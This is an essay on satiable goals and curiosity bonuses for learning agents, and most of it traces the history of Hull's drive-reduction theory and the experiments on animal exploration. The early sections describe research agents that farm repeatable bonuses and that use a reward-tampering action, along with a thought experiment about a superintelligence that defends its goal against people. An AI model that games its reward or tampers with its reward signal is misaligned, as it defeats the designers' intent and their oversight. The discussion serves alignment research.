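# Satiable Drives and the Exploration That Capable Agents Need

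## What satiable goals and curiosity rewards are

A satiable goal is one that an agent can meet in full. Beyond some point, more of the good adds nothing or does harm. Someone who has drunk enough water has no use for another litre, and five more would be dangerous. A curiosity reward is an extra reward that the designer of a learning machine gives it for finding something new, surprising or instructive, on top of the reward for its actual job. In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull traced all behaviour to satiable needs, but psychologists later dropped his theory, largely because animals explore even when they lack nothing. Exploration raises a similar problem for designers of artificial agents, who want to know whether an agent with a satiable goal will explore enough to do its job well, and whether it can still finish once they reward it for exploring.

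Suppose a robot needs a full battery but does not know where the charger is. While its battery runs down, it has a reason to search the building. Once it finds the charger and fills up, does it still have a reason to explore, and should it have one? There may be a closer charger one floor up, or somebody may unplug the known one next week. There may also be nothing to find, in which case every trip uses charge and risks a fall down the stairs for no benefit.

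Robots of roughly this kind are older than the name "artificial intelligence". In 1949 the neurophysiologist Grey Walter showed the press two wheeled "tortoises", Elmer and Elsie, which steered by a single light-sensitive cell. Owen Holland's *The first biologically inspired robots* (2003) recounts that Elsie returned to a hutch containing a charger when its batteries began to fail. Until the battery ran low, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Grey Walter Tortoise, Elsie*, the tortoises danced about near the lighted hutch. Walter named the mock species *Machina speculatrix* after its exploratory behaviour. He designed the tortoises with a list of traits in mind that an animal-like machine ought to have, with exploration and curiosity at the top and self-regulation further down, so the exploration was not a product of the need for charge.

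### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Most of the work on this question uses the terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical signal. At each step the agent is in some *state*, which for the robot is its position and charge. It takes an *action*, such as rolling one metre north or plugging itself in, then enters a new state and receives a number called the *reward*. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, for every state. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase its total reward.

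The word "reward" misleads people who come from psychology. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a reward in this sense is a signal and not an object. The electricity is not the robot's reward. The reward is the number that the designer attaches to getting electricity, and the robot computes that number from its own sensors. (An agent that could reach the signal directly would not need the electricity.)

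An *episode* is one run from a start to an end, for example one day in the building. The *return* is what the agent tries to make large, the sum of the rewards with later ones usually counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ is the reward at the second, and γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. γ matters a good deal for exploration, because exploring means giving up some reward now for reward that may come later. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives on the eleventh step is worth about 3.5 at the start. With γ at 0.99, it is worth about 9, so a robot with the lower γ has much less reason to spend the morning looking for a better charger.

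The *task reward* is the reward for doing what the designer wants. A *curiosity bonus* is an extra reward for novelty, surprise, learning or control. The agent trains on the sum of the task reward and the weighted bonus. The robot might get 20 points for a full battery and a tenth of a point for each room it has never entered. Researchers also call these extrinsic and intrinsic reward, though Singh and colleagues conclude that no hard computational feature separates the two. Evolution could build in a taste for exploring just as it built in a taste for food. In their view, the two kinds of reward differ only in degree, according to how directly the rewarded behaviour leads to reproductive success. For a robot, the designer's purpose takes the place of reproduction.

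*Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots* (Berto, Costa and colleagues, 2023) simulates an agent very close to the one in the running example. The agent moved on a grid of 20 by 20 squares with four charging stations, which it could detect only within six squares. Its battery ran from 0 to 50, and the *set point*, the level at which the agent needs nothing more, was 30. At each step the agent received 1 point if its charge was at the set point, lost a point for every unit below it, or lost half a point for every unit above it. The penalty was larger below the set point because an empty battery ended the agent's life, while an over-full one was only a discomfort. In the basic version, the agent received no reward for seeing new squares.

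Berto and colleagues trained three agents that used up their charge at different rates. The fastest used 3 units a step and stayed inside the stations as long as it could. The slowest also stayed close to the stations, although it used only 0.1 units a step. From the set point, it could have travelled 300 steps before running out, and crossing the grid from corner to corner takes at most 38.

Staying put was a sensible policy because the four stations were identical, and an agent that had found one had little left to find. When Berto and colleagues gave the stations different charging rates, from 1 to 4 units, the slow agent settled near the weakest station and the fast one inside the strongest. Those agents had evidently tried more than one station. They did so because the training procedure began with wholly random actions and cut the random share to one in a hundred as training went on.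 The agents discovered the stations through random moves, and the reward determined how much each discovery was worth.

### Four meanings of "bounded"

People who favour satiable goals often call them "bounded", a word that covers at least four arrangements. Suppose the robot starts with 10 units of charge, the battery holds 50, and the charger adds 10 units per step. The table shows the robot's undiscounted score under each of four rules for four things it might do.

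| Rule | Charge to 20 | Charge to 30 | Charge to 50 | Charge to 30, then ten rounds of draining to 20 and recharging to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped step: 1 point for each step spent taking in charge | 1 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Capped total: points equal to the net gain in charge | 10 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Threshold: 1 point if the run ends with at least 30 units | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set point: at the end, minus the distance from 30, with excess at half weight | −10 | 0 | −10 | 0 |

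Under the capped step, the robot can get at most 1 point at a time, but it can still gain points by repeatedly draining and recharging. A hundred rounds would bring 102 points. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents on a small grid puzzle where they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One version gave a fixed bonus for events such as picking up the key, including repeats. Metoyer trained this version 20 times without a common rescaling of the learning signal. In every run, the agents kept repeating these events for the bonus, with about 297 pick-ups and 77 bonus points per episode.

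Discounting alone doesn't make a goal satiable. With a reward of 1 per step and γ at 0.99, the return can never exceed 100, but every further step still adds to it, so the agent never reaches a point where it has enough.

A cap on total reward is a stronger guarantee. Metoyer also tested a *homeostatic reward*, which rewards the agent for reducing its *drive*, a measure of how far its needs are from their set points. The agent had three needs, each starting at 0.5, and the drive was the sum of their squares, initially 0.75. The needs grew back with time, but the agent could not gain endless reward by relieving them repeatedly, because their growth counted as negative reward and relieving them again only recovered what the agent had just lost. Over a whole episode, the rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so they cannot exceed 0.75. The cap also holds with discounting.

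Even so, an agent with a capped total still has reason to continue until it reaches the cap. The robot in the table still prefers 50 units to 30. The problem is worse when the agent can approach the cap but never reach it. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a superintelligence whose only goal is to paint one particular car red. It could keep using energy to make sure that the car was red and to defend it against anyone with blue paint. If its score is the probability that the car is red, the total can never exceed 1, but raising the probability from 99.99% to 99.999% still increases the score.

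A threshold removes the reward for that last stretch. A robot with 30 units of charge scores the same as one with 50, and a painter that needs to be only 95% sure can stop there. Once the robot has 30 units, it is indifferent between charging further and unplugging, so what it does next depends on the rest of the design.

Only the set point gives the robot a reason to leave the charger. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) defines drive as the distance from the set point in either direction, so a meal that rewards a hungry animal gives an overfed one a negative reward. In the table, charging to 50 is just as bad as stopping at 20, because the excess is twice as large as the shortfall but counts half as much.

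One reward can be bounded in some of these senses and not in others. The agents of Berto and colleagues had a set point and could earn at most 1 point per step, but they could earn it at every step. Over the longest training episode, 5,000 steps, the undiscounted sum could approach 5,000, although with the experiment's discount factor of 0.9 the return could not exceed 10. Such an agent can have enough charge, but each further step at the set point adds reward, so anything that threatened to cut the episode short would lower its expected reward.

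Some satiable needs recur. A robot that leaves its charger with 50 units of charge and uses 1 per step is down to 30 after twenty steps and will eventually have to return. It seeks the charger repeatedly for as long as it runs, but each bout of seeking ends, and the drain rate determines how often a new one begins. This leads to little exploration, because once the robot has learned the way to the charger, it only has to repeat the trip.

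### Three questions

Some alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems act as people intend, want those systems to have satiable goals because an agent that already has enough gains little by taking more. In March 2026, Alex Mallen argued in Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* that developers should consider satisfying an AI's unintended preferences when doing so takes few resources, much as a stable society ensures that nobody has to steal to eat. Mallen does not expect this to restrain an AI vastly more powerful than humanity.

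Whether an agent with a satiable goal also needs a curiosity bonus may depend on how capable it is. A robot with a low battery already has a reason to search, and one that can foresee the next low battery may have a reason even when its battery is full. But a simpler learner that moves at random may never reach the only charger if it is forty rooms away, and so may never receive the one reward it could learn from. Yoshida and colleagues regard homeostatic reward and intrinsic motivation as complementary. They suggest, but do not show, that intrinsic motivation could improve exploration under homeostatic reward.

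The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that combining a satiable want, such as the want for oxygen, with an insatiable one produces an insatiable overall goal. A curiosity bonus could easily have this effect on the robot, even though its designer capped its want for charge. Whether it does depends on the bonus. A bonus for the first visit to each square of a 20-by-20 grid runs out after 400 rewards, but a bonus for every surprise continues as long as the building keeps producing surprises.

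Both questions presuppose that boundedness protects people, and Metoyer's experiments give some reason to doubt it. In one set of runs, Metoyer added an action that instantly reset the agent's needs to zero. Using it is a form of *reward tampering*, which means raising reward by changing the signal or its inputs instead of doing the task. The cap on reward held. An agent that used the action and ignored the puzzle could earn at most 0.75, while on each of 200 sampled layouts an agent could earn at least 1.46 by solving the puzzle. Boundedness had made ignoring the puzzle a losing strategy, as intended, but agents learned to solve it in only 2 of 80 runs with the action available, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

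## Hull's drive-reduction theory and the experiments against it

An agent receives Metoyer's homeostatic reward when it relieves its needs. The Yale psychologist Clark Hull thought that all animals, including humans, learn from roughly this kind of reward. He set out the theory in *Principles of Behavior* (1943) and hoped to derive the behaviour of mammals from a short list of equations. In his theory, hunger, thirst and a few other bodily needs would explain both a rat's run through a maze and a clerk's day at the office.

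### From bodily need to habit

In Hull's theory, a need is something the body lacks, and it produces drive. Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci's *A History of Human Motivation Theories* lists four needs from Hull's 1943 book: food, water, sex and the avoidance of pain. Drive in Metoyer's agents only measured unmet need, but Hull also considered it the energy that gets an animal moving.

Drive alone doesn't tell a rat where to go. The direction comes from habits, which are connections between a stimulus and a response, such as the sight of a lever and the act of pressing it. In a revision of the theory from 1949, Hull, in *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries*, gave the strength of a habit as

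H = 1 − 10⁻ᵃᴺ

Here N is the number of times that the response has paid off in the presence of the stimulus, and a is a constant that sets the speed of learning. If a is 0.03, habit strength is about 0.5 after ten successes, 0.75 after twenty and 0.87 after thirty, so the early successes matter most. To get E, the animal's tendency to respond, Hull multiplied habit by drive:

E = D × H

The 1949 version has three further factors, for the intensity of the stimulus, the amount of food and the delay before it arrives.

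Because Hull multiplied drive by habit strength, a rat with zero drive won't press the lever, however well trained it is. If he had added the two terms, a well-trained rat would go on pressing after a full meal. Hull also held that at least some drives partly activate habits formed under other drives, so a thirsty rat will to some extent run a route it learned when hungry. The animal acts only if E passes a threshold, and when two responses compete, it makes the one with the higher E at that moment.

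In Hull's theory, habits form when a drive falls. A rat in a box with a lever moves about because it is hungry, and sooner or later it leans on the lever. Food drops, the rat eats, and its hunger falls. This slightly strengthens the connection between seeing the lever and pressing it, even if the rat doesn't know that pressing the lever brings food.

In the 1943 book, Hull wavered over whether the need itself or the sensations that come with it had to fall. By 1949 he had put the sensations into his postulate. Part of the later argument depended on this distinction, because a sweet taste might quiet the sensation of hunger without supplying any energy.

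Most of what people do has no direct link with food, water, sex or pain. Hull explained this behaviour by *secondary reinforcement*, in which a neutral stimulus that regularly accompanies a fall in drive comes to reinforce behaviour by itself. If a food dispenser clicks at every delivery, then after enough meals a rat will learn new responses that produce only the click. Another stimulus can become reinforcing through the click in the same way, so a reinforcer can be many steps removed from the original meal. Money is the usual human example. Drives can also be learned. A tone that has repeatedly come before a shock produces fear, which is itself a drive, so getting away from the tone counts as drive reduction.

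As Ryan and colleagues explain, a secondary reinforcer gradually stops working unless it is sometimes paired again with the primary reinforcer that gave it its power. One way to refute the theory is therefore to find something that animals keep working for even though no food or relief ever follows.

### Why psychologists liked it

In 1932 the physiologist Walter Cannon brought wide attention to *homeostasis*, the body's regulation of its own water, salt, sugar and other variables. *Hull's Theory* (Dewey, 2007) describes how Hull extended this idea from organs to behaviour. A cold person shivers, and if shivering isn't enough, puts on a sweater. Both responses serve the same end, so it seemed reasonable to explain them with the same science.

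The theory was also simpler than the older hedonistic view, in which pleasure pulled an animal forward and pain pushed it. According to Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, the drive theorists used only pain, which supplied the push, while learning from its reduction supplied the direction.

Measurements of hunger and thirst roughly fit the theory. *Animal Motivation* (Warden, 1931) collected experiments at Columbia University in which rats had to cross an electrified grid to reach something on the other side. Males taken straight from a cage full of food crossed to more food an average of 2.7 times in 20 minutes. After four days without food they crossed 19.1 times, and after eight days, when starvation had presumably weakened them, 9.8 times. Crossings for water peaked sooner, at 21.1 after one day without water, and fell to 7.5 after six. Hull's 1949 curve for hunger has much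 the same shape. Drive peaks about 59 hours after the last meal, then declines as the animal weakens, and by about 100 hours it is too low to produce any action.

### Rewards that meet no need

Saccharin tastes sweet but supplies no energy and passes through the body chemically unchanged, so it is a good way to test whether a reward has to relieve a need. In 1950, Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby gave it to hungry rats. The rats preferred a saccharin solution to water and learned to choose the side of a T-shaped maze where they could drink it, even though it did not reduce their need for food.

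Hull's followers could reply that sweetness might be a secondary reinforcer, like the click, because nearly everything sweet that a rat has tasted, starting with its mother's milk, came with calories. If so, sweetness should lose its effect as the rat keeps getting it without calories, but Sheffield and Roby's hungry rats went on working for it.

Something about sweetness does wear off. *Conditioned Hypoglycemia* reports that saccharin alone lowers blood sugar, apparently because the body has learned to prepare for sugar at a sweet taste. Long access to saccharin extinguished this response, while long access to glucose, which is sweet and nutritious, did not. So drive theorists were right that the taste had a learned link with food, and the link broke when the food stopped coming. If the value of saccharin as a reward had rested on the same link, it should have faded too. (A drop in blood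 sugar is also a strange candidate for the relief of hunger.)

A better reply was to fall back on Hull's later wording, in which the sensation of hunger has to fall for the rat to learn. A sweet mouthful might dull that sensation for a moment, and the rat would learn from that moment. This is hard to rule out, but it gives up the idea that animals learn whatever their bodies need, since a rat could starve while learning to find saccharin.

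Electrical stimulation of the brain was harder to explain this way. The National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999) recounts that Olds was giving a rat quarter-second bursts of current through an electrode in its brain as it walked about an open area, and noticed that it kept returning to where it had received the last one. Olds and Peter Milner then let rats stimulate themselves by pressing a lever, and published the finding in 1954.

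Olds later gave figures from many such animals. With the current off, rats pressed the pedal about 25 times in the first hour and about five times an hour or less after that. They pressed it more in the first hour because they had to step on it to look out of the box. With the current on, they pressed at least 200 times in the first hour, and at the best electrode sites they reached 5,000 to 7,000 presses an hour. Olds had also placed 76 electrodes to try to sample the middle and front of the brain at random. The rats sought more current at 36 of these points and avoided it at only 11.

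He then put rats in a box much like Warden's, where they had to cross an electrified grid to keep stimulating themselves. Well-fed rats endured far more painful shocks for the stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food endured for a meal. In some cases the drive for stimulation seemed at least twice as strong as hunger.

Whether the rats ever had enough depended on where the electrode was. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus, a brain region that helps to regulate hunger and thirst, pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. A rat with its electrode further forward, in the septal area, pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had access for one hour a day, but only 1,000 times in total when it had access all day.

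Olds claimed to have refuted only one implication of drive theory. The theory identifies drive with massive stimulation of the nervous system and reward with the decline of that stimulation. An electrode adds stimulation, and the rat treats it as a reward, so reward can't simply be a decline. But Olds also thought that the current excites cells that are normally active when an animal gets food or a mate. A defender of Hull could accept that and compare the electrode to a finger pushing a fuel gauge to "full". Food would still be rewarding because it reduces hunger, but the reward itself would now be a separate event in the brain that usually follows a fall in drive and can also occur without one.

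### Exploring with nothing lacking

Unlike responses to saccharin or electrodes, exploration is ordinary behaviour in a healthy rat. A rat placed in a new cage, or returned to its old one after fifteen minutes away, will explore it before doing much else. Hungry rats have been known to finish exploring before they eat. Henry Nissen, who worked with Warden, studied what rats would endure for the chance to explore. His study first appeared in 1930, and Warden reprinted it.

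Nissen used 20 male rats about six months old. They always had food and water in their cages, and they had spent the previous five weeks away from females. Males have a low sex drive after that long apart. On the far side of the electrified grid, he replaced the usual small compartment with a box full of passages and corners, and added wood shavings, blocks, corks and a rubber mat. Each rat made five practice crossings, with the shock on only for the last. In the 20-minute test, a rat got 8 to 10 seconds in the box after each crossing before Nissen lifted it back to the start.

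The rats crossed 6.0 times on average. Earlier, fed rats had crossed to food 2.7 times, rats with plenty of water had crossed to water 3.7 times, and sexually active males had crossed to an empty compartment about 3 times. By the statistics of the day, the chance that these differences were real ranged from 92 to more than 99 in 100, and Nissen wrote that the result suggested an exploratory drive but did not prove one. The new box also gave the rats more room to run than the old compartment, though he thought this mattered little because they could exercise in their home cages.

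Exploration came last in Warden's ranking. Mothers crossed 22.4 times to reach their pups, thirsty rats 20.4 times to reach water, hungry rats 18.2 times and sexually deprived rats 13.8 times. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since Warden tried several lengths of deprivation for hunger and thirst and used the peak results, but tested exploration under only one condition. Nissen suspected that his rats would have crossed more often if he had first shut them in a small dark box. The rats also lost interest quickly, making 48 of their 120 crossings in the first five minutes and only 20 in the last five.

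Nissen ran his experiment thirteen years before Hull's book came out, so he wasn't trying to refute it. But as Ryan and colleagues point out, crossing the grid would have raised the rats' arousal instead of lowering it, and drive theory couldn't clearly explain why they crossed.

Later experimenters asked whether animals would also learn something new just to explore. Harry Harlow, Margaret Harlow and Donald Meyer (1950) left a mechanical puzzle with four rhesus monkeys for twelve days. The monkeys had to undo a set of fastenings in the right order to open it, and they got no reward for doing so. In tests on the thirteenth and fourteenth days, they opened the puzzle quickly and often, and did far better than four monkeys who hadn't practiced. Harlow's monkeys would work at such puzzles for hours. According to Singh and colleagues, the term "intrinsically motivated" goes back to a paper Harry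 Harlow published that year on this behavior.

The experimenters then put food in the puzzle, and the practised monkeys got worse at it. If secondary reinforcement had made puzzles attractive, through a past association with food, adding food should have helped. The result counts against that explanation, but not decisively, because the monkeys may have lunged for the food and skipped steps.

Robert Butler (1953) shut monkeys in a closed box with two small doors marked by cards of different colours. If a monkey pushed the right door, it could look out at the laboratory for 30 seconds. The wrong door stayed locked. The monkeys learned which colour to push and kept pushing it through long sessions, with the view as their only reward. Macmillan's *Brain Maintenance*, drawing on later work by Butler and Harlow, reports that a toy train in the next room was a strong incentive and a bowl of fruit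 a weaker one. The monkeys could only look at the fruit, but by Hull's account the sight of food should still be among the best secondary reinforcers, and the toy train had never been paired with food.

K. C. Montgomery (1954) let rats that had enough food and water choose between the arms of a Y-shaped maze. One arm led to a large maze with many passages, of the type Nissen had adapted for his box, and the other led to nothing of interest. The rats learned to take the arm to the large maze. When Montgomery swapped the arms, they learned to go the other way.

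The rats and monkeys learned specific new responses, some of them more than once, and in Hull's theory only a fall in drive, or a stimulus that has accompanied one, can reinforce a new response. This learning is stronger evidence against Hull's theory than a rat wandering about its cage, since restlessness could come from a drive the experimenter forgot to satisfy.

### Is exploration a by-product of feeding?

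One defence was that animals learn to explore because exploring has led to food. Nissen had already sketched this idea in 1930 as one of two guesses about the origin of the exploratory drive. Hunger makes a young animal restless, so it moves to new places, some of which contain food. After enough repetitions, novelty itself becomes attractive.

This is more plausible than it may seem. A wild rat encounters something new before many of its meals. The pairing is irregular, but responses that were rewarded irregularly take much longer to extinguish than responses that were rewarded every time, so a rat might explore for long stretches without finding anything. And because novelty takes many forms, finding nothing in one place need not discourage the rat from exploring the next.

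Nissen's laboratory rats, however, had grown up in uniform cages, with little to explore and no reward for exploring. Their food was always in the cage, the most familiar place they knew. If food makes its surroundings attractive, these rats should have come to prefer familiar places.

Singh and colleagues also note that children explore very soon after birth, before they could have had the many pairings with food that the secondary-reinforcement explanation requires. The chance to explore also continues to reinforce behaviour without further pairing, whereas a secondary reinforcer loses its effect. Singh and colleagues quote the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who concluded that as evidence accumulated about when exploration begins and under what conditions, it became less and less likely that exploration derives from hunger, thirst, pain or fear.

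Arlo Myers and Neal Miller, who had done much to develop drive theory, tested the idea directly in 1954. They taught hungry rats to go through a door into another compartment for food. Some rats had more of this training than others, and some had none. Then, when all the rats were well fed, they had to learn to press a bar to open the door. If the meals had made the second compartment attractive, the rats with food training should have had the advantage. But the rats that had never eaten there also learned to press the bar, apparently just for the chance to explore the other compartment. Myers and Miller reported that they had failed to find a learned drive derived from hunger.

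A defender of the feeding explanation could still point out that exploration fades, as it did in Nissen's 20 minutes. *Visual stimulus complexity and food vs. food alone as rewards for rats* cites Myers and Miller for a similar effect, that rewards of this kind can lose their power fairly quickly when trials are close together. This fading looks more like satiation than extinction. A fed rat stops eating and is hungry again the next day, and Butler's monkeys likewise came back to the doors on later days. Under extinction, a response that has permanently stopped producing food may recover somewhat after a rest, but it gets weaker from one day to the next.

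Hull's theory could also account for varied behavior without assuming any interest in novelty. He proposed that every response creates a small drive against repeating it, which fades with time. A rat that has just turned left in a maze should therefore tend to turn right on its next run, whatever is there. Montgomery tested this in 1952 with a cross-shaped maze, starting rats from either of two opposite ends. When a rat's starting end changed between runs, it had to repeat its last turn to reach the arm it had not just visited. The rats alternated between places rather than turns, so a drive against repeating a turn could not explain their behavior.

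### Or is there a drive to explore?

The other defence was to add a drive to explore to the list, as Montgomery himself did. This is legitimate, because psychologists infer hunger from behaviour too. An animal works for food, learns for food and stops when it has had enough, and rats respond to novelty in much the same way.

Montgomery also had evidence that exploration competes with hunger, as one drive might compete with another. In 1953 he let fed and hungry rats explore a small Y-shaped maze for ten minutes a day. Exploration followed a similar curve in both groups, but the hungry rats explored about a quarter less. Multiplying their scores by 1.32 made the two curves match. This supported the idea of an exploratory drive, but it conflicted with another part of Hull's theory, in which hunger should energise everything an animal tends to do. Other experimenters found that hungry rats explored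 more, so the result was weak evidence for either conclusion.

A more basic difficulty concerns the order of events. In Montgomery's account, new surroundings arouse the exploratory drive, and exploring them reduces it. But then a rat that turns towards the large maze is heading for something that will raise its drive. It could have had no exploratory drive at all by staying in the dull arm. Hull's animals learn from relief, and they shouldn't go looking for things to be relieved of, any more than people skip lunch for the pleasure of being hungry at dinner. (Some people do, but Hull's theory doesn't explain them.)

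Myers and Miller avoided this problem by suggesting that monotony and confinement raise the drive, while variety and freedom to move lower it. On this account, a monkey in a closed box is bored, the view relieves its boredom, and it learns to open the door just as a hungry rat learns to press a lever. This puts the events in the order that drive reduction requires. The account also predicts, as Nissen had guessed, that the longer an animal sits in a dull box, the harder it should work to get out or see out. A boredom drive would be satiable, like hunger, with quiet periods after the animal has seen enough.

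Hull's theory could accommodate exploration, but only with a drive that was harder to define and control than his original ones. Those drives began with something the body lacks, and an experimenter could set them by withholding food or water for a known number of hours. Nobody knew what the body of a bored monkey lacks. Nissen had speculated that the sense organs need stimulation as muscles need exercise, but admitted that any real answer was remote. Confinement could serve as a measure of deprivation, but it deprives an animal of several things at once. Nissen decided against shutting his rats in a small box before the test because it might also have built up a need to run about.

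Without an independent measure, it is circular to say that a rat explores because it has an exploratory drive, since the evidence for the drive is that the rat explores. Harlow also proposed a drive to manipulate things, Butler wrote of a motive for visual exploration, and Nissen thought that rats probably had a separate drive for muscular activity. Warden had doubted from the start whether exploration belonged with the other drives, because a drive was supposed to aim at a particular thing and exploration is more or less random. If defenders of a theory that began with four needs can add another need for each new behaviour, the theory can accommodate any new behaviour without having predicted it.

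Some of the findings did not seriously threaten Hull's theory. Saccharin might reduce the sensation of hunger, and the electrode might directly produce an effect that food normally produces. Nissen's result was modest enough to leave room for doubt. The experiments of Butler, Montgomery, and Myers and Miller were harder to explain, because well-fed animals learned new responses when the reward was a look at something. Either the animals had a drive with no known bodily need behind it, or they learned without reducing a drive. Both explanations departed from the 1943 theory, although positing a boredom drive kept its central rule that reward works by reducing a drive.

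In 1961, years after all these experiments, Brown still judged Hull's account of drive, as amended by other theorists, the most explicit available and probably the most useful in *The Motivation of Behavior*. The theory had other problems besides exploration. Dewey describes how predictions from Hull's equations often failed, and how researchers kept adding variables and adjusting constants until they gave up, about thirty years after Hull proposed the theory. By then Berlyne, Robert White and Edward Deci had begun to build theories in which curiosity or a sense of competence does not depend on a bodily need, and Richard Ryan later joined Deci in that work.

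## Whether curiosity itself can be satisfied

Curiosity about one question can be satisfied while the taste for such questions remains. A person who finishes a detective novel stops wondering who did it, but may start another the same evening. A large lunch, by contrast, removes most of the interest in all food for several hours. In notes on the research, Boris Smus observes that people satisfy their curiosity about one subject at a time, such as invertebrates, whereas eating brings a general feeling of having had enough.

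The psychologists who replaced Hull's theory disagreed about whether curiosity can be satisfied, partly because they meant different things by the word. An animal can tire of one object or of looking and learning altogether. A robot that has mapped its whole building has nothing left to find there, but it may still have a drive to map other buildings.

### Questions that close

Berlyne stayed closest to Hull. In 1954, according to Psych Web's *Competence Motivation*, he defined curiosity as a drive that novel things arouse and continued exposure reduces. A rat that sees a strange block of wood becomes curious and sniffs it until the curiosity fades. The rat learns to investigate because relief follows the sniffing. Berlyne gave conflict and uncertainty a similar role. An animal that can't tell whether a shape is prey or a predator has reasons both to approach and to flee, and a better look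 resolves the conflict.

Curiosity about a particular object can be satisfied, and the effect lasts longer than a full stomach does. The sight of food still excites a hungry rat after a hundred meals, but the rat ignores a block of wood it has encountered a hundred times. Berlyne explained this loss of interest with Hull's account of extinction, in which part of the loss recovers with rest and part is permanent.

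In *The psychology of curiosity*, Loewenstein (1994) described curiosity as a feeling of deprivation that arises when people notice a gap in what they know. The feeling is intense but passes quickly, and the answer tends to disappoint. Psych Web adds that curiosity grows as people feel they are getting closer to the answer. On this account, curiosity has a clear end point, because finding the answer closes the gap.

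Whether the questions ever run out is another matter, and it depends on how many new ones each answer raises. Suppose that each answer raises m new questions on average. One initial question then leads to an expected total of

1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m)

questions, as long as m is below 1. If m is 0.5, the total is 2, and if m is 0.9, it is 10. Once m reaches 1, the sum has no limit, even though the person can answer every single question. In an empty corridor m is presumably close to 0, and in a science it may well be above 1.

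People don't pursue every gap in their knowledge, however. According to *The demand for and avoidance of information*, people become curious about specific unanswered questions that have caught their attention, and they tend to avoid information about things they dislike thinking about. But the paper also notes that people want to know countless things they have no practical use for.

Marvin and Shohamy (2016) also draw from Loewenstein's theory the idea that information is rewarding in itself. This weakens the case that curiosity has an end point. A deprivation ends once it is relieved, but something valuable in itself may stay worth having however much of it a person has, as money does for most people.

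### A preferred amount of stimulation

In 1949 Donald Hebb, a psychologist at McGill University in Montreal, thought the brain was active by nature and needed no separate drive to set it going. An experiment by his colleagues Bexton, Heron and Scott changed his mind. They paid students $20 a day, far more than the students could earn elsewhere, to do nothing and to see, hear and touch very little. Hebb (1955) reports in *Drives and the C.N.S. (Conceptual Nervous System)* that the students were content for perhaps four to eight hours and then became increasingly unhappy. One student, who badly needed money, left for a hard-labour job that paid $7 or $8 a day.

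The students came to want stimulation of almost any kind. Some could ask for a recording of a talk for six-year-olds on the dangers of alcohol, and a student might request it 15 to 20 times in 30 hours. Others kept asking for an old stock-market report. A gap in knowledge can't explain the fifteenth request, because by then the student knew what was in the talk. The students seem to have lacked stimulation rather than information, though the experiment also deprived them of company and movement.

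Hebb proposed that animals have a preferred level of arousal, meaning the general alertness that a system in the brain stem maintains. An increase in arousal is rewarding below that level, and a decrease is rewarding above it. This preferred level is a set point like the one Yoshida and colleagues give their agents. It also explains why people seek mild danger and frustration, as in bridge or golf, which was puzzling under drive reduction.

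Hebb also cited a school experiment he had reported in 1930. The school told some 600 pupils aged 6 to 15 that they no longer had to work. Pupils who disturbed others had to go out and play, and those who behaved well could do more work. Within a day or two, all of them found they preferred working to not working, "within limits", and they learned more arithmetic than pupils had in previous years. This is weak evidence about curiosity because the novelty of the arrangement or the wish to please a teacher could have produced much of the effect. Still, it suggests idleness was below the children's preferred level too.

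William Dember and Robert Earl made a similar proposal about complexity in 1957, in which too little is boring and too much is chaotic. Edward Walker later added that things become simpler to an animal each time it encounters them. A difficult piece of music should therefore become enjoyable with repetition, and eventually dull. Psych Web connects this with a study of 151 young people who tried plain yogurt, which most of them disliked at first. After repeated tastings, 92 of them liked it more. That fits the initial rise in enjoyment that Walker predicted, but the later boredom is what matters for exploration.

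If curiosity has a preferred level of stimulation, an animal wants only a limited amount at any one moment, but it still needs an endless supply of new things. A hungry rat can return to the same feeder every day of its life, but a maze provides less stimulation on each visit. Even if the amount that satisfies the rat stays constant, it has to keep finding new places to get it.

A theory of a preferred level can also explain both approach and avoidance after the fact. Sheldon (1969) observed that laboratory studies mostly showed animals approaching new things, while many field studies suggested that avoiding them was more common. Young chimpanzees, for instance, kept away from strange objects until they had lived near them for a long time, and Butler's monkeys would not learn to open a door to see a large dog. A defender of the theory can say that the animals that approached were below their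 preferred level and those that stayed away were above it. Unless the level is measured separately, that is as circular as inferring an exploratory drive from exploration.

Walker's version predicts that an animal will first avoid a very strange object, then explore it more and more, and finally lose interest. Several experiments found this rise and fall in exploration. Fear explains it equally well, though, because an animal that gradually stops being afraid will also explore more until the novelty wears off.

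### Motives without a last act

In 1959 Robert White grouped curiosity, play and exploration under a single motive for competence, which he called *effectance motivation*. Its reward is the pleasure of having an effect on one's surroundings. Unlike a search for food, which ends in a meal, this motive has no final satisfying act. A child who stacks blocks and knocks them down usually starts stacking again. Psych Web describes competence motives as "never really satisfied".

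In White's account, the motive is fairly mild, gives way to urgent hunger or pain, and occupies the time when neither is pressing. Robert Woodworth had said something similar in 1918. As Ryan and colleagues explain, he thought that bodily drives often interrupt an animal's exploring and handling of things but don't cause it.

Abraham Maslow, who had worked in Harlow's primate laboratory (New World Encyclopedia, *Harry Harlow*), separated deficiency needs, such as food and safety, from growth needs, such as the need to develop one's abilities. He thought that deficiency needs lose their force when people meet them, but that growth needs tend to get stronger. Someone who learns a little mathematics, for example, may want more of it than before. If Maslow was right, satisfying this kind of curiosity increases it. However, he relied largely on clinical experience and the lives of people he admired,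 which is much weaker evidence than a controlled experiment would give.

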